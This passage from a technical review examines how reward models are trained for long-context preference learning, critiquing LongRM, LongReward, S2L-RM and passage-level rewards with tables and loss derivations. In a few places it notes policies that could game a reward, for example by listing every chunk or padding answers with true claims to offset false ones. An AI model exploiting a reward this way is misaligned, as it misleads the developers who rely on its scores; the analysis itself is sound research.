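Padding a prompt doesn't change the wording of the answers, so it shouldn't trigger this fault. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar simplifying assumptions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same. In practice, though, answers to long prompts are usually new, so an implicit reward trained on short pairs would have to handle both unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar length.

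### What developers report

Developers of large models have often used short data for preference training and found the results acceptable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that for Meta's models with a 128K-token window, DPO on short contexts alone did not harm long-context performance if the model was already good at long tasks after SFT. SFT on short data alone did cause significant regressions, which Meta fixed by adding synthetic long examples that made up only 0.1% of the mix.

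This matches the SoLoPO experiments, where short SFT lowered the score at 32K and short DPO raised it. But finding no harm is weaker than finding carry-over, because a DPO stage that had no effect on long prompts would also pass Meta's test.

In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba make the stronger claim that short samples are enough to improve alignment with human preferences and that the improvement generalises to long tasks. Their models accept a million tokens, but the preference pairs used to train them had at most 8,192. After training on these pairs, the 7B model's score on LongBench-Chat, a test of long-context conversation, rose from 7.32 to 8.08, the 14B model's from 8.56 to 8.76, and Qwen2.5-Turbo's from 7.60 to 8.34.

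The scores suggest that some of what the models learned from short pairs carried over, at least for the 7B and Turbo models. The comparison can't establish whether short pairs are sufficient, because it includes no model trained on long pairs. A conversational test may also reward a better style of answer, which is the part of preference training that even a sceptic would expect to transfer.

"Short" also means different things here. Qwen's short pairs are up to 8,192 tokens long, while the long contexts in the SoLoPO experiments average 7,500. By Qwen's standard, both policies that Sun and colleagues compared were trained on short contexts. The results are therefore compatible, since pairs of several thousand tokens may carry over to much longer prompts while pairs of about a thousand do so less well. However, we can't tell from the upper limit how many of Qwen's pairs came near it.

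Qwen used only short instructions in reinforcement learning partly because training on long contexts takes a lot of compute and few reward models give suitable signals for long tasks (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Since the practice is partly due to weak long-context reward models, its popularity is poor evidence that long-context feedback has no value.

In *MiniMax-01* (2025), MiniMax ran DPO at 8,192 tokens, then a separate DPO stage on entirely long-context data, with sequences of up to 1,032,192 tokens. It then returned to 8,192 tokens for online reinforcement learning. MiniMax presumably expected the long-context stage to help, but the recipe alone doesn't show how much it did.

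Preference training on short sequences remains in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends its models' context to 262,144 tokens in stages, then runs DPO on sequences of about 4,096 tokens, about 1/64 of that length. Its online version of DPO allows 2,048 tokens each for the prompt and the answer.

Training on both short and long pairs may be better than training on either alone. *LongReward* (2024) compares policies after DPO on short preference data, on long data, and on both. Mixed data improved long-context performance about as much as long data did, and the resulting policy followed short instructions about as well as one trained on short data. Long pairs alone also helped with short instructions, so some of what a policy learns carries over from long prompts to short ones too. Like the other developers' results, these are for policies, and a separate reward model might respond differently.

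### Would a few thousand long pairs be enough?

Short preference pairs may not be sufficient on their own, but they may teach a model so much about judging that it needs very little long-context feedback afterwards, perhaps only thousands of samples. This is a guess, but if it is right, developers could spend far more on each judgement. A developer with $2 million for long-context feedback who needs 1,000 judgements can spend $2,000 on each. That might buy ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time, enough to read a long record properly. The usual objection that people cannot annotate such material at scale would then be much weaker, because so few annotations would be needed.

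A developer could also combine cheap and expensive labels, for example by training a reward model on hundreds of thousands of weak labels, then training a second output layer on about 1,000 careful judgements to predict where the weak labels are wrong.

Some of the results above point in this direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been preference-trained on short data when Sun and colleagues ran DPO on it with 5,000 long pairs, which raised its RULER average from 44.0 to 62.2. But training on short pairs produced most of that gain too, the labels came from automatic comparison with a reference answer, and the score again measures a policy rather than a reward model. Meta repaired SFT by making 0.1% of the examples long, but SFT is a different kind of training.

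A proper test would train one reward model on short pairs, then train copies of it on different numbers of long pairs, for example 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each copy would then score long pairs from tasks that none of them had seen. Other copies should train on the same numbers of extra short pairs, to separate the effect of length from that of more data. Training a model only on the long pairs would show how much the short pairs contribute. If accuracy levels off at around 1,000 long pairs, the guess is about right. If it is still climbing steeply at 10,000, or improves only on tasks like those in the long training pairs, careful human feedback would again be too expensive for most developers.

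## How is a reward model trained to judge over long contexts?

Enlarging a reward model's context window does not make it a good judge of long prompts. The most complete alternative so far is LongRM, a training method that Tang and colleagues published with Long-RewardBench. In this method, a strong model judges answers using only the relevant passages, and a smaller model then learns to reach the same judgement from the full context. This raises scores considerably, though mostly from well below chance to slightly above it.

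### Why a longer window isn't enough

Tang and colleagues first tried two standard ways of extending Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a generative reward model, from 32K to 128K tokens: fine-tuning on long examples and YaRN (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023). Many language models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vector, each at its own speed. YaRN slows the slow rotations so that distant positions produce angles within the range the model was trained on. It leaves the fast rotations unchanged because they encode the order of nearby tokens, and it slightly sharpens attention.

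Both methods slightly improved long-context accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, the benchmark with short prompts. Tang and colleagues also report a strong "length-induced bias" at 128K, their target length, but don't define the term.

Some loss on short prompts is unsurprising with YaRN. Peng and colleagues warn that a fixed scale factor (here 4, for a window four times as long) can reduce performance on inputs shorter than the original window. As a remedy, they describe recomputing the factor for each input so that short inputs keep their original positions. Tang and colleagues don't mention trying this.

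The fine-tuning baseline also looks weak. According to the appendix, Tang and colleagues padded its examples with zeros or cut text to reach the target length. Zeros give the model nothing to search through, and cutting can remove the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that this crude extension fails, but a more careful version might do better.

### Labels from a short context, training on a long one

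LongRM starts from a difficulty with labels. Even strong language models judge unreliably at 128K tokens, so their verdicts on full-length prompts would be poor training data. Tang and colleagues instead obtain each verdict from a short prompt and attach it to a long one. For questions about documents, they proceed as follows:

1. Weaker models answer a question from a long context that mixes relevant and distracting passages, which yields answers of varying quality.
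2. Tang and colleagues pick out the chunks of context that matter for the judgement and set the rest aside.
3. A stronger model receives the question, a reference answer, the critical chunks and one of the weaker models' answers. It writes an analysis and a score from 0 to 10.
4. The discarded chunks go back in until the context reaches its target length, which can be 128K tokens.
5. The reward model learns, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to write the stronger model's analysis and score when given the full context.

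The stronger model also uses a rubric. An answer that correctly uses only a small part of the key evidence gets a 4 for faithfulness, which measures whether the context supports the answer. The reward model is never given the rubric, so it has to learn the standard from examples.

The other tasks need different constructions. For summaries, Tang and colleagues put a short text between two tags inside a long document, and the judge assesses a summary of only the tagged part. For safety, a model writes a narrative around a short exchange and hides it in a long, neutral passage. For code, they insert a snippet into an unrelated codebase, and the judge assesses an explanation of the snippet.

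This fine-tuning stage uses 5,000 questions that take several facts to answer, 2,000 summaries, 1,000 safety examples, 3,000 chats and 500 code examples. The data includes short-context examples from public reward-model datasets, which should help the model keep its existing skills.

### What padding assumes

The label remains valid only if the discarded chunks were irrelevant. For example, a contract might define early termination on page 2 and amend that definition on page 60. If the selection step finds the definition but misses the amendment, the stronger model will approve an answer based on the old definition. Padding then restores page 60, and the reward model learns to approve that answer despite the amendment. In this case, the training would teach it to ignore context that it was meant to learn to use.

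A lot depends on how the critical chunks are chosen, and the LongRM paper gives little detail on this. *LOGO* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier method from the same group, scored each 512-token chunk by the number of named entities it shared with the question. This takes little compute, but a chunk that refers to a firm only as "the company" would get no credit for mentioning the firm.

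One case in the LongRM appendix shows how padding the context can make the explanation in a reference judgement wrong. The question is about earthquakes, but the answer begins with a discovery about kidney disease, which it attributes to "Passage 21". The reference judgement gives the answer 2 out of 10, partly because Passage 21 is not in the short context used for judging. However, the answering model probably took the passage from the full context, and padding would put it back. The low score still seems fair, but the explanation would teach a reward model to claim that a passage is missing when it is there.

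Padding with unrelated documents would be safer than padding with discarded chunks from the same source, because unrelated documents are much less likely to bear on the answer. It would also make the judge's task easier, since the discarded chunks resemble the relevant ones and are more realistic distractors. Tang and colleagues could have measured how often the discarded chunks bear on the answer by having people read them for a few hundred examples.

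The recipe also helps little when most of the context matters. If the compression rate ρ is near 100%, almost nothing can be discarded, and the stronger model would have to judge the full-length prompt. The tagged summaries avoid this problem because the relevant text is short and its location is marked for the judge. But this teaches a model to ignore text outside the tags, which is much easier than checking a summary of a whole report.

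### Voting on judgements

The next stage is meant to make the judge's verdict agree with its explanation. Tang and colleagues split each comparison of two answers into two scoring tasks. Several strong models score each answer on its own and explain the score, so that no model can favour whichever answer comes first.

Suppose five models give answer A scores of 8, 8, 7, 8 and 3, and answer B scores of 4, 3, 4, 4 and 9 (the numbers are invented). Four of the five score A higher, so A becomes the preferred answer. The reward model is then trained to imitate an explanation from one of those four models and to avoid explanations like those from the fifth. Tang and colleagues discard cases without a clear consensus.

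Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all share a weakness, such as a bias towards confident answers, the majority is no better than a single model.

The vote measures agreement between models, but the original problem was a judge that explains why A is better and then picks B. An outlier's score may fit its own explanation and differ only from the other models' scores. Training against outliers can make a judge more accurate, but it doesn't directly test whether verdicts match explanations.

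### The loss

Let q be the question, c the context and R the set of candidate answers. J_w is the preferred judgement, and J_l^(1) to J_l^(V) are V rejected ones. The reward model π_θ minimises

L = −E[log σ( (β/|J_w|) · log π_θ(J_w | q, c, R) − (β/(V·|J_l|)) · Σ_j log π_θ(J_l^(j) | q, c, R) − γ )]

The sum runs over the rejected judgements (two in the experiments). Each log-probability is divided by the judgement's length in tokens, |J|, because long texts have low total probabilities however good they are. The expression therefore compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred judgement with that of the rejected ones. β scales this difference, and the loss drops below 0.69 only when the scaled difference exceeds the target margin, γ.

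This is a ranking loss on an implicit reward, but it ranks judgements about answers rather than the answers themselves. Tang and colleagues call the stage reinforcement learning, although it trains on a fixed set of judgements, as DPO does.

The objective comes from LOGO, which Tang, Sun and colleagues designed for policies that generate answers to long prompts. They extended SimPO to use several rejected outputs because a long-context answer can be wrong in many ways. Like SimPO, LOGO does without a reference policy to save memory.

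The paper's main text gives β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, but its appendix swaps the two values. With the main text's values, an average token of the preferred judgement would have to be e^(2.5/0.5) ≈ 148 times as likely as one of the rejected judgements. With the appendix's values the factor is about 1.22, which is far more plausible and close to the settings used in LOGO. For example, if the preferred judgement has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected ones have −1.2 and −1.4, the difference from the rejected judgements' mean is 0.5, and the appendix's values give a loss of 0.39. The appendix also lists an extra term, with weight 0.05, that the printed loss omits. In LOGO, such a term keeps the model close to what it learned in fine-tuning.

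This stage trains on 6,300 examples from the new data and 80,000 pairs from two public preference datasets with short contexts.

### How much the training helps

Tang and colleagues applied both stages to four generative models. The table shows percentages. "Overall" covers all of Long-RewardBench, including the rankings, while the next four columns cover only choices between two answers, with the mean taken over six lengths from 4K to 128K:

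| Model | Training | Overall | 4K | 32K | 128K | Mean over lengths | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | none | 27.5 | 65.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 30.7 | 84.4 |
| | fine-tuning | 38.6 | 62.7 | 40.9 | 63.5 | 53.1 | 83.6 |
| | both stages | 43.7 | 65.4 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 31.3 | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 38.4 | 81.5 |
| | fine-tuning | 38.6 | 60.7 | 37.2 | 67.8 | 53.6 | 79.1 |
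| | both stages | 43.9 | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 27.0 | 48.5 | 37.2 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 70.6 |
| | fine-tuning | 35.7 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| | both stages | 40.5 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 80.9 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | none | 32.8 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 82.1 |
| | fine-tuning | 36.1 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 82.3 |
| | both stages | 37.8 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 81.7 | 63.9 | 82.4 |

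All four models improve overall, and three keep or improve their accuracy on short prompts. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, loses 3.4 points on RewardBench, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to new kinds of training data. LongRM still avoids most of the short-context damage that plain window extension causes. The 80,000 short pairs may well be the reason, but no experiment leaves them out.

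Much of the gain probably comes from learning to give a verdict in the required format. At 128K, where almost all of Con-J's original outputs were unusable, its score rises from 0.8% to 73.9%. Selene-Mini, which already returned verdicts at every length, gains only 7 points on average. Tang and colleagues don't report how many outputs were invalid before and after training, and they don't compare LongRM with simply restricting the original model's output to a valid verdict.

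The most discouraging results are at 32K, where the four trained models score between 48.2% and 58.4%. The reported percentages imply 137 pairs at this length, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so only Selene-Mini is distinguishable from chance, and only barely. The much higher scores at 128K should be interpreted cautiously because the mix of tasks is different at that length, and Qwen2.5-72B scores 80.8% there without any of this training.

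### Does an 8B model match Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Tang and colleagues claim that their 8B models match Gemini 2.5 Pro and beat models of around 70B parameters. The average scores support this. Their best LongRM, Qwen3-8B, reaches 43.9%, against 40.9% for Gemini and 42.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. But random choice gets 37.5%, so Qwen3-8B is only about six points above chance and Gemini about three. Under the appendix's definition of the ranking score, which puts chance at about 43.4%, Qwen3-8B's lead over chance almost disappears.

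On the pairwise items, whose labels look more trustworthy, the trained Qwen3-8B scores about 61% and Con-J about 59%. Gemini also scores about 59%, so the claim to match it holds. But Qwen2.5-72B scores 63%, and its mean over the six lengths, 65.5%, is higher than that of any LongRM in the table. The claim to beat 70B-scale models therefore depends on the ranking items.

Training a 7B model to this level takes impressively little compute. The two stages together use 3.75 billion tokens and take at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, excluding the compute used by the stronger models that write the labels. But matching Gemini 2.5 Pro is a low standard on this test, because Gemini gets about four in ten pairs wrong.

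### The discriminative version

The case for LongRM is weaker for discriminative reward models. They don't write judgements, so the fine-tuning stage has no purpose, and Tang and colleagues' released code skips it. Training minimises the usual logistic ranking loss on data that includes long contexts.

GRM-Llama3-8B improves from 47.6% to 50.5% overall, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B from 50.1% to 52.4%. The Skywork model gains almost 10 points on questions about long documents and 7 on citations, but loses 7 on summaries, 7 on safety and 5 on mathematics, which contradicts Tang and colleagues' description of consistent improvement on all tasks. Its pairwise accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each task, rises only from 71.9% to 72.1%, so almost all of its overall gain comes from the ranking items.

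Tang and colleagues suggest that strong discriminative models have little room to improve and that their long-context dataset is too small. The first explanation is hard to accept for a model that gets 28% of pairs wrong. A simpler explanation is that much of the benefit of LongRM for generative models comes from learning to return a usable verdict, which discriminative models could always do. Even before long-context training, the 8B Skywork model scores higher overall than every generative LongRM, so it would be the better starting point for a developer who needs only a score.

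### Using the judge to train a policy

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because it affects the policy. Tang and colleagues tested this effect with 4,000 prompts from a dataset of contexts between 32K and 128K tokens. A language model wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model chose one. They then fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers.

With the trained Con-J as judge, Llama-3.1-8B's average on LongBench, a test of long-context tasks, rose from 34.97 to 35.90. With the original Con-J, it fell to 34.56. For Qwen3-8B, which was also the base model for its own judge, the average rose from 37.81 to 38.01 with the trained judge and fell to 37.54 with the untrained one. These differences favour LongRM but are small, especially for Qwen3-8B. The original Con-J is also a weak baseline, since it rarely gives a valid verdict on the longest inputs. Choosing answers at random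 would have been a useful control.

### Successors and alternatives

No one seems to have independently replicated LongRM, although the code and trained models are public. Subramanian used the benchmark but did not test any LongRM model. Tang and colleagues themselves left LongRM out of *MemoryRewardBench*, which would have been a good test of whether the training carries over to new tasks.

Some later work avoids padding by using tasks that a program can check. Shum, Hui and colleagues (*SWE-RM*, 2025) trained a reward model on records of agents trying to fix software. They labelled each record by running tests on the agent's code, so nobody had to decide which parts of the record were relevant. The model outputs YES or NO, and the score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Using the model to choose among 32 attempts per problem raised the share of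 problems that Qwen3-Coder-Max solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. However, these records are long answers rather than long prompts. Shum and colleagues also acknowledge that software tests are sometimes too specific or unrelated to the problem.

Their results count somewhat against the hope that a few thousand long examples are enough. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 records could choose worse as the number of attempts grew, because more attempts meant more chances to give a bad one a very high score. The models chose better with more data, up to about 25,000 records. With 100,000, their scores were also much better calibrated, i.e. closer to the actual chance of success. However, the records came from one demanding domain, and the experiment doesn't show how much prior training on short preference pairs would have reduced the need for data.

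Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy at picking the best attempt poorly predicts its usefulness in reinforcement learning. Two reward models improved the choice among attempts by 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The one that failed was worse at separating successes from failures across all attempts, and its calibration error was three times as large. Tang and colleagues report neither measure for LongRM, so its accuracy on pairs is weak evidence about whether its scores would be safe to optimise against.

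Another approach trains the policy directly, without a specially trained long-context reward model. *LongR* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a context-use reward computed by an unmodified 4B-parameter model. *LongRLVR* adds a checkable reward for selecting the right supporting passages, because a reward for the final answer alone gives almost no signal about which passages to use. This addition raised a 14B policy's score on RULER questions from 73.17 to 88.90. Such rewards suit training questions whose supporting passages are already known, but a developer would still need a judge to score an open-ended research report.

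## Can a short-context reward model judge long tasks if the context is cut down?

A short-context reward model can judge some long tasks if a developer first cuts down what it has to read. In *LongReward*, GLM-4, a language model from 2024, agreed with human preferences on 66% of pairs when it judged answers against short pieces of a document. When it read the whole document and compared the two answers directly, it agreed on only 57%. The judge needs no long-context training to work from short pieces, but it can't consider anything they leave out.

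### Replacing the context with a reference answer

*S2L-RM*, a NeurIPS workshop paper from 2024, replaces the long context with a reference answer. A factual verifier compares the policy's answers with the reference and keeps those within a "trust region" around it, presumably those whose facts agree. Any short-context reward model can then score each remaining answer using only the question and the reference.

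For the question about *The Collegian*, the reference answer would be 1960, so the verifier could discard "No answer" without access to either passage. The reward model would then choose between answers that both give 1960, perhaps favouring the one with the clearer explanation. This division of labour is sensible because reward models trained on short prompts should be fairly good at judging clarity. However, the abstract calls the experiments preliminary and gives no figures, so the method is still only a promising idea.

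The method also depends heavily on the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, the verifier discards correct answers and keeps those that repeat the error, which corrupts every preference pair for that question. Writing a good reference may require a person to read the whole document, though only once per question. A language model could write it at much lower cost, but the reference would then contain the model's own long-context mistakes. Users' new questions usually come with no reference, so the method is better suited to making training data than to scoring answers after deployment.

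A correct answer can also be far from the reference. Two good summaries of a long report may share few facts, and a strong policy may find something important that the reference omits. The verifier could then discard the best answer. A wider trust region would keep more of these answers but also more incorrect ones.

If both answers in every pair pass the verifier, they will differ mostly in style. DPO on such pairs would teach the policy little about using the context, unless the developer also uses some answers that failed the verifier as the rejected ones.

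### Checking an answer in pieces

LongReward needs no reference answer. A strong language model gives each answer four scores from 0 to 10, and their average is the reward. To score helpfulness, the model is given only the question and the answer, and assesses whether the answer is relevant and meets the user's requirements. To score logicality, it checks for contradictions and mistakes in reasoning or calculation, again without the context. Both prompts include examples of scored answers, and the model writes an analysis before giving each score.

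Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the document supports. The judge splits the answer into factual statements, each about a sentence long, leaving out introductions and conclusions. For each statement, a retriever finds the five most relevant 128-token chunks of the document. The judge then decides whether these chunks support the statement fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). An answer with seven fully supported statements, two partially supported and one unsupported scores 10 × (7 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 8. Each check uses at most 640 tokens of context, or 1% of a 64,000-token document.

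To score completeness, the judge extracts the information relevant to the question from every 4,096-token chunk of the document. It then uses all the extracts together to assess whether the answer leaves out anything important.

The researchers tested this on 464 pairs of answers that they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Agreement with human preference (%) |
|---|---|
| LongReward, all four scores | 66.2 |
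| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1 |
| LongReward without logicality | 62.3 |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8 |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8 |
| Short-context reward model, no document | 58.3 |
| GLM-4 comparing both answers, whole document | 57.1 |

Without either of the two scores that use the document, LongReward does no better than a reward model that never sees the document. The standard error is about 2 points if the pairs are independent, but the pairs come from only 50 test questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Agreement of 66% looks modest, although the researchers cite an earlier finding that about 65% is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

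GLM-4 is an old model, and direct judging has improved since. GPT-5.6 reached about 81% on Long-RewardBench with the full context in its prompt, although those pairs have different labels and probably larger differences in quality. The strongest models may therefore no longer need this help, which takes tens of model calls per answer.

### What policies learn from these scores

To train policies, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair, and ran DPO. GPT-4o then rated the policies on long-context tasks. The Llama-3.1-8B policy's average rose from 55.0 to 59.9 and the GLM-4-9B policy's from 56.6 to 62.1. Pairs chosen by the short-context reward model, which was not given the documents, led to averages of 56.2 and 59.9. For GLM-4-9B, that was more than half of the improvement.

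Human readers also preferred the new Llama policy. Its answers won 54% of blind comparisons with the original policy's answers and lost 8%. However, the readers were two of the researchers, and there were again only 50 questions.

The results on factual accuracy are more mixed than *LongReward* suggests. In a separate check, the share of facts supported by the document rose from 91.9% to 92.9% for the Llama policy, but the average number of facts per answer also rose, from 21.8 to 32.9. The average number of unsupported facts per answer therefore rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 after training. For GLM-4-9B, it rose from 1.6 to 1.8. This can happen because the faithfulness score measures a share, so a policy can offset a false claim by adding several true ones.

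### When the retriever misses something

A retriever, like the selection step in LongRM, may find a contract's termination clause but miss a later amendment. This is especially likely if the amendment reads only "Clause 4.2 is deleted", because it then shares almost no words with the claim being checked. LongReward's completeness check may miss it too, because the judge reads the amendment separately from the clause and cannot tell that clause 4.2 is the one on termination.

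The same could happen with *The Collegian* in a much longer context. If the two passages are in different chunks, the chunk that gives the university's founding year doesn't mention the newspaper, so a judge extracting relevant information from it has little reason to select the year.

Claims that something is absent are even harder to check, because five retrieved chunks cannot confirm that a contract has no termination clause. LongReward instructs the judge to mark a statement as unsupported if it is largely unrelated to the retrieved chunks, so the judge may penalise an answer that correctly reports an absence.

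Question-answering experiments suggest that the main difficulty is finding the right passages. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had selected from the context. Qwen scored 63.0% on MuSiQue questions with these passages and 45.0% with the full context. However, Gemini had seen the correct answers when it chose the passages, which no retriever could do in practice.

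The gain is much smaller with an ordinary retriever. In *LongR*, Qwen3-8B scored 34.6 on LongBenchV2 with a retriever and 33.0 without one. On contexts of 32K to 128K tokens, it scored slightly lower with the retriever. *LongR* suggests that passages similar to the question may omit the context needed to connect the evidence. The version with retrieval also ran without the model's thinking mode, so the effect of retrieval alone is unclear.

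### Rewarding a policy for finding the right passages

Several methods from 2026 train the policy to find the evidence itself. In *LongRLVR*, the policy lists the numbers of the chunks it considers relevant before it answers, and a program compares them with an annotated list. The score is

F = 5PR/(4P + R)

where P is the share of listed chunks that are relevant and R is the share of relevant chunks that are listed. R counts for more because missing one fact can ruin an answer. If 4 of 64 chunks are relevant, a policy that lists 6 chunks and gets 3 right scores 0.68. Listing all 64 gives R = 1 but an F of only 0.25.

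The paper also proves why a reward for the final answer alone is a weak signal. Suppose an answer is correct only if the policy selects all four of the chunks it needs, and the policy selects each independently with a probability of 10%. Selecting one of them then helps only when the policy also selects the other three, which happens on average once in 1,000 attempts. Rewarding each relevant chunk directly avoids this 1,000-fold weakening of the signal.

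LongR doesn't need an annotated list. The policy quotes passages while it reasons, and an unmodified Qwen3-4B model measures how much easier each quotation is to predict with the question and document than without them. If the average loss per token falls from 5.0 to 0.5, the reward is 1 − 0.5/5.0 = 0.9. Any exact quotation becomes easier to predict when the document is present, so irrelevant quotations can also receive a reward. In the paper's tests, relevant evidence still scored higher than irrelevant names, numbers and facts in every example. But the 4B model has to read the full context, so this method doesn't shorten the input.

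Guan and colleagues come closest to using a short-context judge. Their generative reward model reads only the question and the passages the policy extracted from the context, and rates the passages from 1 to 5. It chose the best of six sets of passages 69% of the time at first and 74% after several rounds of further training. This training needs questions with known answers because it uses only cases where a high rating went with a correct answer or a low rating with a wrong one.

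All three methods improve the policy's answers by more than a reward for correct answers alone:

| Method | Policy | Test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | With passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRLVR* | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | LongBenchV2 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| *LongRLVR* | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | LongBenchV2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| *LongR* | Qwen3-8B | LongBenchV2 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
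| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | average of eight tests | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

Both policies in the LongR comparison received the same instruction to quote the document, so the gain of 4.4 points can't come from the instruction alone.

Passage rewards work only as a supplement to the reward for correct answers. When the LongRLVR researchers removed the reward for correct answers, the policy improved quickly at first and then got worse. Guan and colleagues found that raising the weight of the evidence reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average score from 63.1 to 59.2, the same as with no evidence reward.

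The quality of the annotations matters too. In LongRLVR, a language model wrote the questions, marked the evidence and rated the results. Training the 7B policy on the lowest-rated examples instead of the highest-rated ones reduced its LongBenchV2 score from 38.6 to 34.8. If the annotating model overlooks a relevant passage, the policy loses reward for finding it.

The reward model that Guan and colleagues use has the same limitation as LongReward's faithfulness check. It can detect that the termination clause answers the question, but if the policy hasn't extracted the amendment, nothing in the reward model's input justifies a low rating for the clause.

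### When nearly all of the context matters

These methods help less when the compression rate ρ is close to 100%. In LongRLVR, a policy could then list every chunk and get a nearly perfect score without understanding any of them. LongReward's completeness check also saves little. A 64,000-token report has about sixteen chunks, and if the judge extracts 500 tokens from each, it must assess the answer against 8,000 tokens of notes, a length at which several of the generative judges on Long-RewardBench already did badly.

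The summarisation results in *LongReward* are consistent with this. After DPO with LongReward, the Llama policy scored 43.2 on summaries and the GLM policy 48.5, compared with 42.7 and 48.2 when the reward model never saw the documents. Checking the document added almost nothing here, whereas on questions about several documents it added 6.2 points for Llama. But GPT-4o rated the summaries against reference answers, without the source documents, so it could have missed improvements in faithfulness.

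S2L-RM has an advantage when the whole document matters, because the reference answer can still be short. Comparison with a reference should work well when the answer is a single correct figure based on every row of a long table. It is much less suitable for summaries, because good summaries can differ so much.

Agent records are a harder case because most of their length is in the answers being compared, so cutting down the prompt hardly helps. A developer could split each record into pieces, as LongReward splits a document, but the judge could then miss errors that span several pieces. For example, deleting a file at step 5 may look harmless until the agent needs it at step 45, and a judge that sees these steps separately could approve both.

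## How does the ranking loss change when the context around the same two answers grows?

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt raises the logistic ranking loss only if it narrows the margin between the chosen answer's reward and the rejected one's. Sun and colleagues ran the one direct test, and the margin shrank for most pairs as the context grew, but they deliberately chose a judge that is sensitive to irrelevant text.

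### From the short margin to the long one

Let m_short be the margin between two answers given x_short, and m_long the margin between the same answers given x_long. The reward shift of an answer y is the change in its reward when the context grows:

δ(y) = r(x_long, y) − r(x_short, y)

Each long-context reward is therefore the short-context reward plus a shift, and subtracting one answer's from the other's gives

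m_long = m_short + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)

This is pure algebra, so it holds for discriminative reward models and implicit rewards alike, however well or badly they are trained.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer at 2 and the rejected one at 0 with the short prompt, and at 1.5 and 0.3 with the long one (the numbers are again invented). The scores shift by −0.5 and +0.3, so the margin falls by 0.8, from 2 to 1.2. The model's probability for the correct order drops from 88% to 77%, and the logistic loss roughly doubles, from 0.127 to 0.263, even though the model still ranks the answers correctly.

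The order flips only if the margin falls by more than its short-context value. A fall of 0.8 reverses a pair whose short-context margin is 0.5, but not one whose margin is 2. Close pairs therefore flip first, and a benchmark whose answers differ widely in quality may show little loss of accuracy even as the margins shrink.

### Short and long pairs in one batch

The margin also determines how strongly a pair affects training. For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

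−σ(−m) · [∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)]

The bracket gives the direction that widens the margin. The weight σ(−m), the probability the model gives to the wrong order, concentrates training on pairs the model gets wrong or is unsure about. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in DPO, where training without it could make the language model degenerate.

In the example, the weight is 0.119 for the short pair and 0.231 for the long one. If both are in the same batch, the long pair gets about two thirds of the total weight, although nobody has told the model that long contexts matter more. If training widens both margins while the gap between them stays at 0.8, the ratio of the weights rises from 1.9 towards e^0.8, or about 2.2. (The bracket may also differ in size between the two prompts, so the weights alone do not fix how much each pair contributes.)

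This helps when the long pair has the right label, because training then focuses more on the contexts the model handles worse. It does harm when padding has made the label wrong, as with the restored contract amendment that the judge of the short context never saw. A reward model whose scores reflect the amendment might correctly prefer the answer labelled as rejected, giving a margin of −2. The logistic loss gives this pair a weight of 0.881, over seven times that of the correctly labelled short pair, so training would push hardest to reverse a ranking that was correct.

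### A shift common to both answers

The ranking loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so if the long context lowered both rewards by 0.5, or even by 100, the loss would still be 0.127.

Ranking data therefore leave a separate constant undetermined for x_short and for x_long. The ranking loss determines only the difference between two answers' reward shifts, not the individual shift δ(y). Raw scores at different lengths need not be comparable, even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly at every length.

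DPO fixes the constant, but this doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The policy's probabilities must add up to one for every prompt, so the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers must equal one, where r is the implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is therefore relative to what the reference policy usually writes for that prompt.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the true reward is 2 for good answers and 0 for bad ones at both lengths. The reference policy writes good answers 90% of the time given the short prompt but only 30% of the time given the long one. After perfect optimisation, the implicit reward of a good answer is 0.09 given the short prompt and 0.93 given the long one. It is higher only because the reference policy does worse on the long prompt. The implicit reward of a bad answer also rises by 0.84, so the margin is 2 in both cases.

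### When the constant matters

The constant matters when scores from different prompts are compared, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset for training or to accept any answer that scores above a fixed threshold.

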